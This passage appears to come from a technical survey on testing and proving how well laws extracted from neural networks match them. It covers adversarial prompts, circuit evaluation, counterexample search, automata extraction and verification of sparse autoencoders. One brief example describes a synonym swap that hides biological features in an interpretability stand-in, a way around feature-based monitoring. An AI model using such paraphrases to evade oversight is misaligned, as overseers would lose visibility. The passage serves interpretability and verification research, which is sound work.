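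All the rival laws did badly in later tests on prompts unlike the training data. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered prompts so that one step of gradient descent would return a chosen wrong answer. A simplified linear transformer followed the altered prompts to that answer almost perfectly. GPT-2-style transformers became less accurate, but their answers didn't move to the chosen value. Their answers also differed more from those of least squares as the chosen value became more unusual. Prompts built against one large transformer often failed on another that differed only in its random starting weights, so a law extracted from one network may not hold for another network trained the same way. Anwar and colleagues note that these differences in behaviour don't show what the transformers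 compute instead.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test, which made the hidden weights, and so every y in the prompt, about ten times larger. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, the Newton-type method and least squares are all linear in y, so making every y ten times larger makes their predictions ten times larger and their mean squared error 100 times larger. The transformer's error grew by a factor of about 100 million. The 12-layer network therefore wasn't computing any of the three, at least at the new scale. One change of scale tested all three at once, which is more efficient than comparing them in pairs.

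Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how to describe the evidence. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding essentially gradient descent, while *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites both gradient descent and Newton-type accounts. Part of the disagreement arises because the papers study different networks. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) derives the update rule algebraically from a trained linear transformer and proves that it converges at a second-order rate. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that transformers that write out intermediate steps can learn the heavy-ball method after training first on a gradient descent teacher and then on the true weights.

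The algorithm a model learns seems to depend on its architecture and training. For standard transformers, a second-order method describes behavior on ordinary prompts better than plain gradient descent does, but the results after a change of scale are evidence against both as general laws.

### The correct answer as a rival

Least squares has an unfair advantage over rival laws because it is the right way to solve the problem. Any network that does the task well will agree with it, however the network works. In every task, the rule that defines the correct answers is a candidate law, and it describes the network perfectly on each input the network gets right. Any other law that describes the network on those inputs must give the same answers, so only the network's mistakes can show that another law describes it better than the task's own rule.

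Zhang, Geng and colleagues applied this test to circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026). In one task, the model completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. The prompt mentions the giver twice and the recipient once, and the correct continuation is the recipient's name. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how often four circuits chose the same name as GPT-2 when average signals replaced the rest of the network. The last row is the task's own rule.

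| Circuit | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| "Always the recipient" | 100% | 0% |

Over all prompts, the rule "always the recipient", which ignores the network entirely, agrees with GPT-2 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent for the best of the four circuits. Three of the circuits came from methods designed to match GPT-2's output probabilities, including on the prompts it gets wrong, so the poor results aren't simply due to rewarding correct answers.

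Part of the gap arises because networks often make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can flip the answer, and a circuit always disturbs the network a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On one set of science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent, below the 54.9 per cent for errors. On the sentence task, the gap remained for every circuit. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced more of the errors (69.4 per cent) than of the correct answers (65.6 per cent).

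Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing errors by searching for attention heads, at particular word positions, to add to the hand-built circuit. On new prompts where GPT-2 made 225 errors, the additions raised the share the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Biasing the original circuit towards the giver's name until it lost the same number of correct answers raised the share to only 20.4 per cent. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit returned to the correct name when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from "snack". The original circuit had left out the object's influence, which affects GPT-2 but is not part of the task's rule.

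For a law with numerical outputs, the tester can plot the law-world error, g − t, against the network-world error, f − t, over many inputs and fit a line through the origin. A slope near 1 means the law reproduces the network's errors, and a slope near 0 means it stays close to the true values. In the earlier example with a true value of 10, a network output of 13 and a law output of 10.2, the slope is 0.2/3, or about 0.07.

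Finding enough errors is difficult. At GPT-2's error rate on the sentence task, collecting 500 takes about 57,000 prompts. Inputs outside the training range usually produce errors much more often, but a law fitted to ordinary inputs may fail there for other reasons, so the tester should report the slope separately for errors inside and outside that range.

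## Searching for inputs that break a law

GPT-2 small predicted the wrong name on fewer than 1 in 100 prompts of the sentence task, and an extracted law can fail even more rarely. Random testing finds such failures slowly. If a law fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

A law with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent can still fail over a wide range of each input. Suppose a law has ten inputs and fails exactly when all ten are in the upper half of their ranges. That region makes up 1/2¹⁰ of the domain, or about 0.1 per cent.

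If N random tests turn up no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the law fails on less than about 3/N of the inputs, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3 per cent. This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it doesn't restrict the size of the errors. The law could still be off by a million on 0.3 per cent of inputs, which would make its average error 3,000.

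The alternative is to look for the worst input directly, by maximising the law-network error

|g(x) − f(x)|

over every x in the stated domain. If the search finds a gap above the tolerance, the tester has a counterexample and can confirm it by running the law and the network again. If it finds none, it may simply have missed the worst input, and only a proof can rule that out. The search needs the right answer at whatever input it tries next, so it suits laws about networks much better than laws about the world.

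### Climbing the gap

Gradient ascent is the obvious method when the inputs are continuous and the tester has the weights. The gradient lists how fast the squared gap changes as each input changes. Each step moves the input in the direction that increases the gap fastest:

x → P(x + η∇(g(x) − f(x))²)

Here η is a step size, and the projection P moves any point that has left the domain to the nearest point inside it. If the domain is a box, P clips each input to its limits. Without P, the search tends to move to very large inputs that the law never covered.

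Gradient ascent finds a local maximum of the gap, which may not be the largest. For example, when a ReLU network approximates x² with eleven straight pieces, the gap has roughly one local maximum per piece, so the tester repeats the search from many random points. If a share p of the domain leads to the largest maximum, k restarts reach it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each of the eleven maxima is reached from an equal share of the domain, 32 restarts give a 95 per cent chance of finding the largest. A restart can begin anywhere in that share, whereas a random test has to land close enough to a maximum for the gap to exceed the tolerance.

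When a law describes a part deep inside a network, it makes sense to search over the inputs to the whole network rather than over the activations. The gradient passes back through the earlier stages, and a real input can cause any failure the search finds.

Some searches need only the network's outputs. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, look for inputs on which a network breaks a safety rule. Replacing the rule's quantity with the gap |g − f| turns their method into a search for counterexamples to a law:

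1. Sample a batch of points at random from a box, which at first is the whole domain. Stop if one of them is a counterexample.
2. Keep the few points with the largest gaps.
3. Pick one of these points and one input variable at random. Shrink the box along that variable, cutting somewhere between the chosen point and each of the poor points.
4. Sample again from the smaller box.

This method uses the points that didn't fail to decide where to look next, which random testing doesn't do. Das and Mohalik tried it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with ten safety rules. It found a violation in every case where other tools had reported one. In most of these cases it was faster than two leading verification tools, often by orders of magnitude.

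Das and Mohalik's method doesn't use gradients, so it works when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. They avoid gradients partly because a ReLU network has none at its kinks, but that is a weaker reason to use the method, since people routinely train ReLU networks by gradient descent. An unlucky cut can remove the worst input from the box for good, so the method needs restarts too.

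Searching over tokens is harder because there is no token halfway between 131 and 132. If the domain is small, the tester can try every input. For example, there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, a manageable number of queries for a small model. With longer inputs, the usual approach is to change one token at a time and keep the change if the gap grows.

### Reading the formula

Before running the network, a tester can inspect the formula for places where it is likely to fail: denominators that reach zero, logarithms or square roots of negative numbers, and factors that change sign, such as 0.01x₂² − 16.31 in the Lorenz formula. There the law predicts drastic behavior that the network may not show.

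Interval arithmetic automates part of this. Each variable gets an interval instead of a number, and every operation in the formula returns an interval that is sure to contain every possible result. If a denominator's interval excludes zero, that denominator causes no pole anywhere in the domain. In *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) use this technique to reject formulas that break known physical rules. They note that it takes less computation than measuring a formula's error on the data.

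The intervals can be too wide, because the arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as if it were independent. Subtracting the interval [1, 2] from itself gives [−1, 1] instead of zero. The arithmetic also treats r and Δx as independent in k/(r(r + Δx)) + 0.08, one of the formulas for the attracting particles. If r runs from 0.5 to 5 and Δx from −5 to 5, the interval for r + Δx is [−4.5, 10], but the true value is never negative, because r is at least as large as |Δx|. It does reach zero when the other particle lies exactly in the negative x direction, so the warning about a pole is correct.

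Haider and colleagues call such checks pessimistic, because they may reject a good formula but never accept a bad one. Checks at sample points are optimistic and can accept a bad formula. In a search for failures, a false alarm adds only a few queries.

Reading the formula can't reveal failures that come from the network, such as its output curve turning into a straight line where the law is smooth. Finding those failures requires one of the other searches.

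### A formula for three-digit multiplication

Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, questions such as 484 × 726, and ran PySR on its answers. For two numbers x₀ and x₁, the selected formula was

x₁ · (1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀) + x₀)

Without the fraction, this formula would be the exact product. The exact product was also on the Pareto front, but the selection rule picked the longer formula. Tan and colleagues think this suggests that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors.

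For most numbers, the fraction barely changes the answer. When x₀ is 500, for example, the fraction is about 0.06, which changes the answer to 500 × 500 by about 31 out of 250,000. But the interval for the denominator runs from −29.64 to 32.96, so the denominator may reach zero. It does when sin x₀ = 1.66/31.3 = 0.053. With angles in radians, as in PySR, two solutions are x₀ = 131.99995 and x₀ = 223.00002.

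Both are extremely close to whole numbers. The table shows the fraction at the four three-digit values of x₀ where it is largest. At all the other values it is smaller than 4.

| x₀ | Fraction, using the published constants | Smallest size, allowing for rounding | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | −660 | 109 | 82% |
| 223 | −1,742 | 121 | 54% |
| 842 | −294 | 90 | 10% |
| 933 | +763 | 111 | 11% |

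(The last two repeat the first two because 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns.)

The published 1.66 could be anything from 1.655 to 1.665 before rounding, and 31.3 anything from 31.25 to 31.35. This close to a pole, that is enough to change the fraction's sign at all four values, so the −660 is not reliable. But for any constants in these ranges, the denominator at x₀ = 132 is at most 0.0092 in magnitude, so the fraction's magnitude is at least 109. The last two columns give these minimum magnitudes.

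One query, 132 × 500, would show whether the model behaves this way. The correct answer is 66,000, but the formula gives about −264,000 with the published constants. Any other constants that round to the published ones give either less than 11,500 or more than 147,000. If the model answers 66,000, the formula is off by at least 54,000. If the model gives a wildly wrong answer of the predicted size, the formula has passed a very severe test. Tan and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next token, so repeating the query should give the same answer. These predictions are calculated from the published formula, and Tan and colleagues don't report running this test.

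The query should use a value of x₁ that wasn't paired with 132 in the fitting data. If the model got one question with x₀ = 132 badly wrong, the search could easily fit that mistake with a fraction that is huge at 132 and tiny nearly everywhere else. The formula would then match the model on that pair but probably not on 132 times any other number.

It would also be wise to check the formula against the search's saved output. The same table in the SymTorch paper has a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula that is probably misprinted, since it converts 30 degrees to 32.4 instead of 86. The multiplication formula looks intact because it gives nearly the right product almost everywhere.

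Other searches could easily miss these failures. The four values of x₀ appear in only 4 of every 900 pairs, so a random sample of 100 pairs has a 64 per cent chance of including none of them. Gradient ascent over the real numbers soon finds a pole, but usually one between whole numbers, such as 100.58. Rounding that to 101 gives a fraction of −0.08. The easiest method is to calculate the fraction at all 900 values of x₀, which needs no queries to the model.

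### Repair by counterexample

Once a search has found a failure, an obvious next step is to use it to improve the law:

1. Propose a law that fits the current data.
2. Search for an input on which it fails.
3. Add that input to the data, with the network's output as the right answer.
4. Refit, and search again.

Computer scientists use the same loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs that must meet a specification. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) had a neural network write short logical conditions from examples, then checked each one with an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. Feeding the failures back to the network nearly doubled the number of problems it could solve. They note that the loop is not guaranteed to end.

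The earlier example of 2x + 0.001x⁵ shows why well-chosen failures are useful. The search returned 2x from data between −1 and 1. Suppose the stated domain runs from −4 to 4 and the tolerance is 0.05.

| Round | Law | Worst input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | x = 4 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2x + 0.016x³ | x = 3.1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2x + 0.001x⁵ | – | 0 |

The cubic in the second round fits the failure at x = 4 exactly but is wrong at x = 3.1. No coefficient for the cubic term brings both points within the tolerance, so the next search has to try a different power, and two inputs are enough to find the missing term.

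Błądek and Krawiec (2022), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, built this loop into symbolic regression. The user supplies data and rules that the formula must obey. In the law of gravity, for example, the force must stay the same if the masses swap places, and must increase with each mass. When a candidate formula fits the data well enough, an SMT solver looks for an input that makes the formula break a rule, and the search adds that input to its tests.

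Rules like these are useful because an ordinary search, guided by data alone, is very unlikely to produce a formula that obeys them. The same two researchers had already observed this in 2019, according to *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021). Their best variant obeyed every rule in 42 per cent of runs on average. It did well on the rule that gravity increases with mass, which ordinary regression methods often broke, but its error on test data was significantly higher than that of some other variants.

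The solver limits what this method can check. Błądek and Krawiec used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) explains that SMT solvers don't fully support functions such as sine, and that each query takes a lot of computation. Such a solver couldn't be relied on to check the multiplication formula, for instance.

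When a solver finds a broken rule, it returns only an input, because many different outputs might obey the rule. Repairing an extracted law is easier in this respect because the network also supplies the right output, so each failure becomes an ordinary data point. The loop doesn't need formal rules. Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea using only training data in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*.

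### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

The best-developed version of this loop for neural networks extracts automata instead of formulas. A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed list of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol of a string, and accepts the string if it ends in one of certain states. The bracket rule that stops counting at four is an example.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, work with recurrent networks, which also read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, after each one. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question:

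- A membership query gives a string and asks whether it belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query gives a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher has to supply a counterexample.

Here the trained network is the teacher. The tester can answer a membership query just by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check.

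Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries by building a second automaton from the network's state vectors. They divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as one state, starting with a single region that covers the whole space. They then explore this automaton and the one from L* side by side, looking for a conflict.

Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different L* states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its data, so there must be some ending after which it accepts one string and rejects the other. The region-based automaton has to treat them alike. At least one of the two automata is therefore wrong about the network, and running both strings with that ending through the network shows which:

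- If L* is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises its automaton.
- If L* is right about both, the network does tell the strings apart. The region is too coarse, and the method splits it.

Neither of the rival automata has to be accurate, because the tester uses their disagreements to choose which strings to try. Every counterexample is genuine because the tester checks it against the network itself.

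Weiss and colleagues compared this with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets among the letters a to z. They gave each extraction 400 seconds. For each automaton, the table gives the share of training strings on which it agreed with the network and the deepest nesting it could handle.

| Network type | Agreement, guided search | Agreement, random sampling | Depth, guided search | Depth, random sampling |
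|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

The guided search found ten counterexamples on the GRU network, each in at most 11 seconds. Random sampling found two, and the second took 33 seconds. One of the guided search's counterexamples was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network wrongly accepted, even though it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

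A search for failures of the law can therefore turn up failures of the network. The clearest case is an LSTM network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. But the extraction failed. After three minutes, L* had produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network does.

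The method did better on simpler languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one of the others, it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either agrees with the network.

Later researchers have varied the way of dividing up the state space. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, for example, do it with hyperplanes.

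### The same method on transformers

A transformer has no state vector that it updates from symbol to symbol. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the final output step instead. They also extend L* to Moore machines, which are automata that attach a label to every state instead of only accepting or rejecting. (Another group trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted an automaton from that. Adriaensen and Maene object, reasonably, that the automaton then describes the imitation.)

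Small one-layer transformers were trained on seven simple languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested on strings of 100, with three runs per language. In 19 of the 21 runs, the method extracted exactly the machine that had generated the training labels, usually in a fraction of a second.

On long strings, the extracted machines did not match the transformers for one of the languages, parity, where the task is to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The transformers got parity right for only about the first 17 symbols on average, yet two of the three extractions returned the perfect parity machine. Over all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6 per cent of the last ten positions in the long strings, which is no better than guessing.

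The likely reason is that the search explores short strings first. The transformers were right on short strings, so the search found no conflict there and stopped. Adriaensen and Maene claim only that the method recovers the correct machine when the transformer has learned the language. A tester who doesn't know whether the transformer has learned it should state a maximum length for the law and make sure the search reaches that length.

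The opposite happened when the training data contained only strings that belong to the language. Transformers trained on "all ones" got none of the last ten positions right on the test strings. The extracted machine predicted their outputs on those strings perfectly, although it was useless as a description of the language. It also showed why the networks failed. They had never seen a string containing a zero, so they had no state for rejecting one.

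### When repair becomes patching

A counterexample no longer tests a law once it has been added to the fitting data. Adding enough terms can make a law fit any finite list of counterexamples, so fitting them is very little evidence that the repaired law is correct.

The law's complexity is the first thing to watch. In the 2x + 0.001x⁵ example, the formula gained one term and then stopped growing. If each new failure adds another term, the law is turning into a list of exceptions. A near-pole at x₀ = 132 would be one such exception if it were added only to fit a single wrong answer.

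Steady growth can also mean that the search is using the wrong type of law. In the bracket experiments, each automaton L* produced handled nesting up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. A rule that counts open brackets would have handled every depth at once, but no finite automaton can count without limit. But if the network stops counting correctly at depth 12, an automaton with the extra states may describe it more accurately than the counting rule. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) use a learning algorithm that needs one round for each state, which lets them stop early when a network's behaviour doesn't fit any finite automaton.

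A more direct check is to repair the law using only some of the failures, say ten out of 20, and then test it on the rest. A real correction should fix most of the held-back failures, while a patch will fix only those it was fitted to. The failures have to be split by region, so that neighboring ones stay in the same group, because a patch for a failure at x = 3.10 will probably also fix one at x = 3.11.

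Repairing the simplest available failure also helps. Weiss and colleagues noticed that long counterexamples often made their automata much larger without making them more accurate on other inputs, so they always used the shortest one they had. For a formula, the equivalent of a short counterexample might be an input with round values, or one that differs from an ordinary input in a single variable.

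### When to stop

Błądek and Krawiec stop their search when the error on a separate set of 75 examples hasn't improved for 25 generations. This limits overfitting, but a set of 75 examples will usually miss rare failures.

For an extracted law, the tester should settle two things before the first search, besides the stated domain and the tolerance: the number of network evaluations each search may use, and the greatest complexity the law may reach. After that, a workable rule is:

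1. **Stop repairing** when two different search methods have each used their full budget without finding a failure.
2. **Give up on the formula** when it exceeds the complexity limit, or when two repairs in a row fail to fix most of the held-back failures. The author can then drop it or claim a smaller domain.
3. **Run one final test** on the law that survives, with new starting points for the searches and N new random inputs. Report the largest gap, the budget and the limit of 3/N on the failure rate.

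The final test needs both random inputs and inputs found by searching. The searches look for the worst failures, which random inputs can miss. But the searches don't sample the domain evenly, so only the random inputs can show how common failures are. A law repaired after this test needs a new test.

Using two search methods can find counterexamples that either would miss alone. In *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016) learned automata from software using both a standard testing method and a fuzzer, which makes small random changes to inputs and keeps those that make the program do something new. On one set of problems, the fuzzer found no new counterexamples, which gave independent support to the learned models. On another set, it found errors that the standard method had missed.

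The search budget is the hardest number to choose. The tester can set it by planting failures and checking whether the search finds them. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the tester could add a narrow bump 0.2 high to the law at a random place and run the search as usual. If the search finds all of 60 bumps planted this way, the 3/N rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of bumps like these. If it misses many, it needs a larger budget or a better method. Real failures may be narrower than the bumps, so the tester should try several widths and report the narrowest that the search reliably finds.

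## Proving a bound on the worst disagreement

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and a long search for the worst input finds a gap of 0.04 between a law and a network. The largest gap in the stated domain is then at least 0.04, but it could be 0.041 or 300. More searching can raise this lower bound, but only a proof can establish an upper bound, meaning a number that the gap never exceeds.

The law fails if the lower bound on the worst disagreement is above the tolerance, and it holds on the whole domain if the upper bound is at or below the tolerance. Otherwise, the bounds don't settle whether the law holds. A high upper bound is not evidence against the law, because the proof may overestimate the worst disagreement.

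### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

The simplest proof combines a grid of test points with a limit on how fast the gap between the law and the network can change. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If it is 10, moving the input by a distance d never changes the gap by more than 10d.

Suppose a law has one input, and the difference between the law and the network has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The tester measures the gap at points 0.01 apart and never finds more than 0.02. Every input between them is within 0.005 of a tested point, so the gap is at most 0.02 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.07 everywhere, which is too loose a bound to show that the law meets a tolerance of 0.05. If the tester halves the spacing and the new points also show gaps of at most 0.02, the bound falls to 0.045 and the law passes.

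The Lipschitz constant must be proved too, because the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on it. Neither ReLU nor tanh can increase the distance between two inputs, so the tester can get a constant for an MLP by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance. Three layers that each stretch distances at most fourfold give a constant of 64. Adding a bound on the law's steepest slope, which interval arithmetic can provide, gives a constant for the difference between the network and the law. This constant is safe but usually much too high, because no input gets the maximum stretch in every layer.

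For a small ReLU network with one input, the largest gap between the network and the law can be computed exactly, without a grid. For example, if the law is x² and the network has one layer of ten units, the network has at most eleven straight pieces on the domain from −1 to 4. On each piece, the law minus the network is a parabola, so the gap is largest at an end of the piece or at the parabola's vertex. That leaves at most 23 points to check, twelve ends and eleven vertices.

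Grids become impractical when there are many inputs. The edge model in the particle example takes twelve numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101¹² points, or about 10²⁴, and a computer that checks a billion points per second would need about 36 million years. The bound would also be looser, because the centre of a twelve-dimensional cell is 0.017 from the nearest grid point. In the example, this raises the bound from 0.07 to 0.19.

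### Following a whole region

Reachability analysis replaces the grid points with regions. The tester starts with a box of inputs and calculates, stage by stage, a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output.

For example, suppose the network computes ReLU(x), the law is 0.5x + 0.25, and x runs from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the network and [−0.25, 0.75] for the law, so the bound on their gap is 1.25. This is much too high because the calculation doesn't account for both outputs coming from the same x.

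Keeping x in the calculation gives a tighter bound. On this domain, ReLU(x) equals 0.5x + 0.25 + e, where e is between −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the law cancels the x terms and leaves only e, so the gap is at most 0.25. This bound is exact because the gap is 0.25 at x = 0.

Zonotopes extend the idea to many variables. A zonotope is a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Weighted sums map one zonotope exactly onto another, but every ReLU that could be on or off adds an error term like e, so the bounds usually get looser with each layer.

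Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the domain. The tester bounds the gap on each piece, sets aside the pieces where the bound is within the tolerance, and splits the others again. In the example, splitting at x = 0 removes e, because the ReLU is inactive on one side and active on the other. But a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so the splitting may take too long to finish.

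### Stand-ins for parts of a language model

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) applied reachability analysis to language models, testing stand-in networks instead of formulas. A unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in to produce nearly the same numbers from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then label each feature with a description of the text that activates it. Stand-ins include transcoders, which imitate an MLP, and sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the activations that pass between layers.

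Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the original on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, each of its output numbers is within δ of the original's. The set serves as a stated domain and δ as a tolerance, although they say only that δ should be "sufficiently small".

To build the sets, they paraphrased each test sentence, recorded the model's activations at a target word, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The mildest paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, and stronger ones replaced every content word before the target word. For the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence.

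They first searched these boxes for activations that changed the stand-in's 20 strongest features as much as possible. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. For nine stand-ins from five models, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 with one synonym and between 0.13 and 0.54 with full rephrasing.

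These figures probably overstate the effect of real paraphrases. A word in GPT-2 has 768 activations at each layer, and most points in a box mix values from different paraphrases in combinations that perhaps no sentence produces. The paper's opening example describes a synonym swap that hides the biological features of a request about culturing a sample, but the researchers found that point by searching the box, not by running a reworded sentence.

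A change in the features may also be correct, because a faithful description has to change when the model does. GPT-2 changes its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the mildest paraphrases. High overlap doesn't show that a stand-in is faithful either, since a stand-in that always activated the same features would have an overlap of 1.

δ-equivalence avoids this problem by comparing the stand-in with the model on the same input. The table shows the median results for a sparse autoencoder on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B.

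| Paraphrase | Largest gap found by search | Proved upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4.1 |
| Synonyms throughout | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7.5 |
| Full rephrasing | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10.3 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, a typical sentence would pass in the first row and remain undecided in the other two. The bounds get looser partly because this autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features. For the fully rephrased sentences, there were 131,037 features, out of 131,072, that the verifier could neither include in those 32 nor rule out.

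Wide boxes can make the bounds too loose to be useful. For an autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2, the median bound was 11 when each activation could move by 0.01 and 51,200 when it could move by 0.5.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained this autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the region that the verifier calculates. This verification-aware training reduced the median bound on the paraphrase boxes by about 90 per cent, but the new median was still about 50, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. On the smallest boxes, where each activation could move by only 0.01, the training nearly tripled the median bound.

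Even after the autoencoder was retrained, the verifier could prove survival under every change within the box for only two or three of the top 20 features. The others may survive too. This figure is hard to interpret because the retrained autoencoder activates about 14 features on average, so a list of 20 often includes some that are switched off.

Much of this carries over to symbolic laws. The definition stays the same, except that a formula replaces the stand-in. The network is as hard to bound as before, but the formula should be easier, with perhaps twenty operations instead of thousands of features. However, if the formula has a denominator that might reach zero, the method gives no finite bound.

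A researcher could also apply the training idea here, by choosing a law's constants to minimise the proved bound instead of the average gap. The network would stay the same, so the bound would still apply to the original, unlike when researchers smooth a network before extracting a law.

### Small enough to check every input

Some networks have so few possible inputs that a tester can test every one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 small networks to multiply elements of S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, which gives a third. The network receives two rearrangements, scores each possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score. Checking all 120² = 14,400 input pairs took 2.2 seconds.

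This brute-force check proves exactly how accurate the network is, but it doesn't require any understanding of how the network works. An explanation of the network might make the check shorter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a way to grade explanations. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less calculation than brute force. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof has to assume the worst case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

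Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The table gives the average guarantee for four of their proofs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
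| Part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than brute force. It relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. The last row has the same network and explanation as the row above, so it shows how much a guarantee can depend on the skill of the person writing the proof.

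Small unexplained errors are a bigger obstacle. The researchers simplified several of the network's matrices separately, and each simplification caused only a small error. But the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was worthless.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers had already published two explanations of networks trained on S5. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network turns each of the two input rearrangements into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Two patterns predicted by this explanation accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in one network's scores.

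Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued instead in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that each unit works with a class of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Whenever the correct answer is outside the coset, the unit raises the scores of the answers outside it. Together, the units give the correct answer the highest score.

Wu and colleagues found the patterns behind both explanations in every network they examined, so the observations aren't in dispute. But when they turned the coset explanation into a compact proof, it guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0 per cent. Such a guarantee is called vacuous because it is true of any network.

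The coset explanation isn't specific enough to give a useful guarantee. It specifies that a unit's input is near zero when the answer is in its class, but not how far from zero the input is otherwise. It requires the unit's output weights to be lower inside the class than outside, but doesn't give their values. It also omits the constants that the network adds to the scores, though removing these constants from the networks didn't make the proof work. The matrix explanation doesn't cover how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either.

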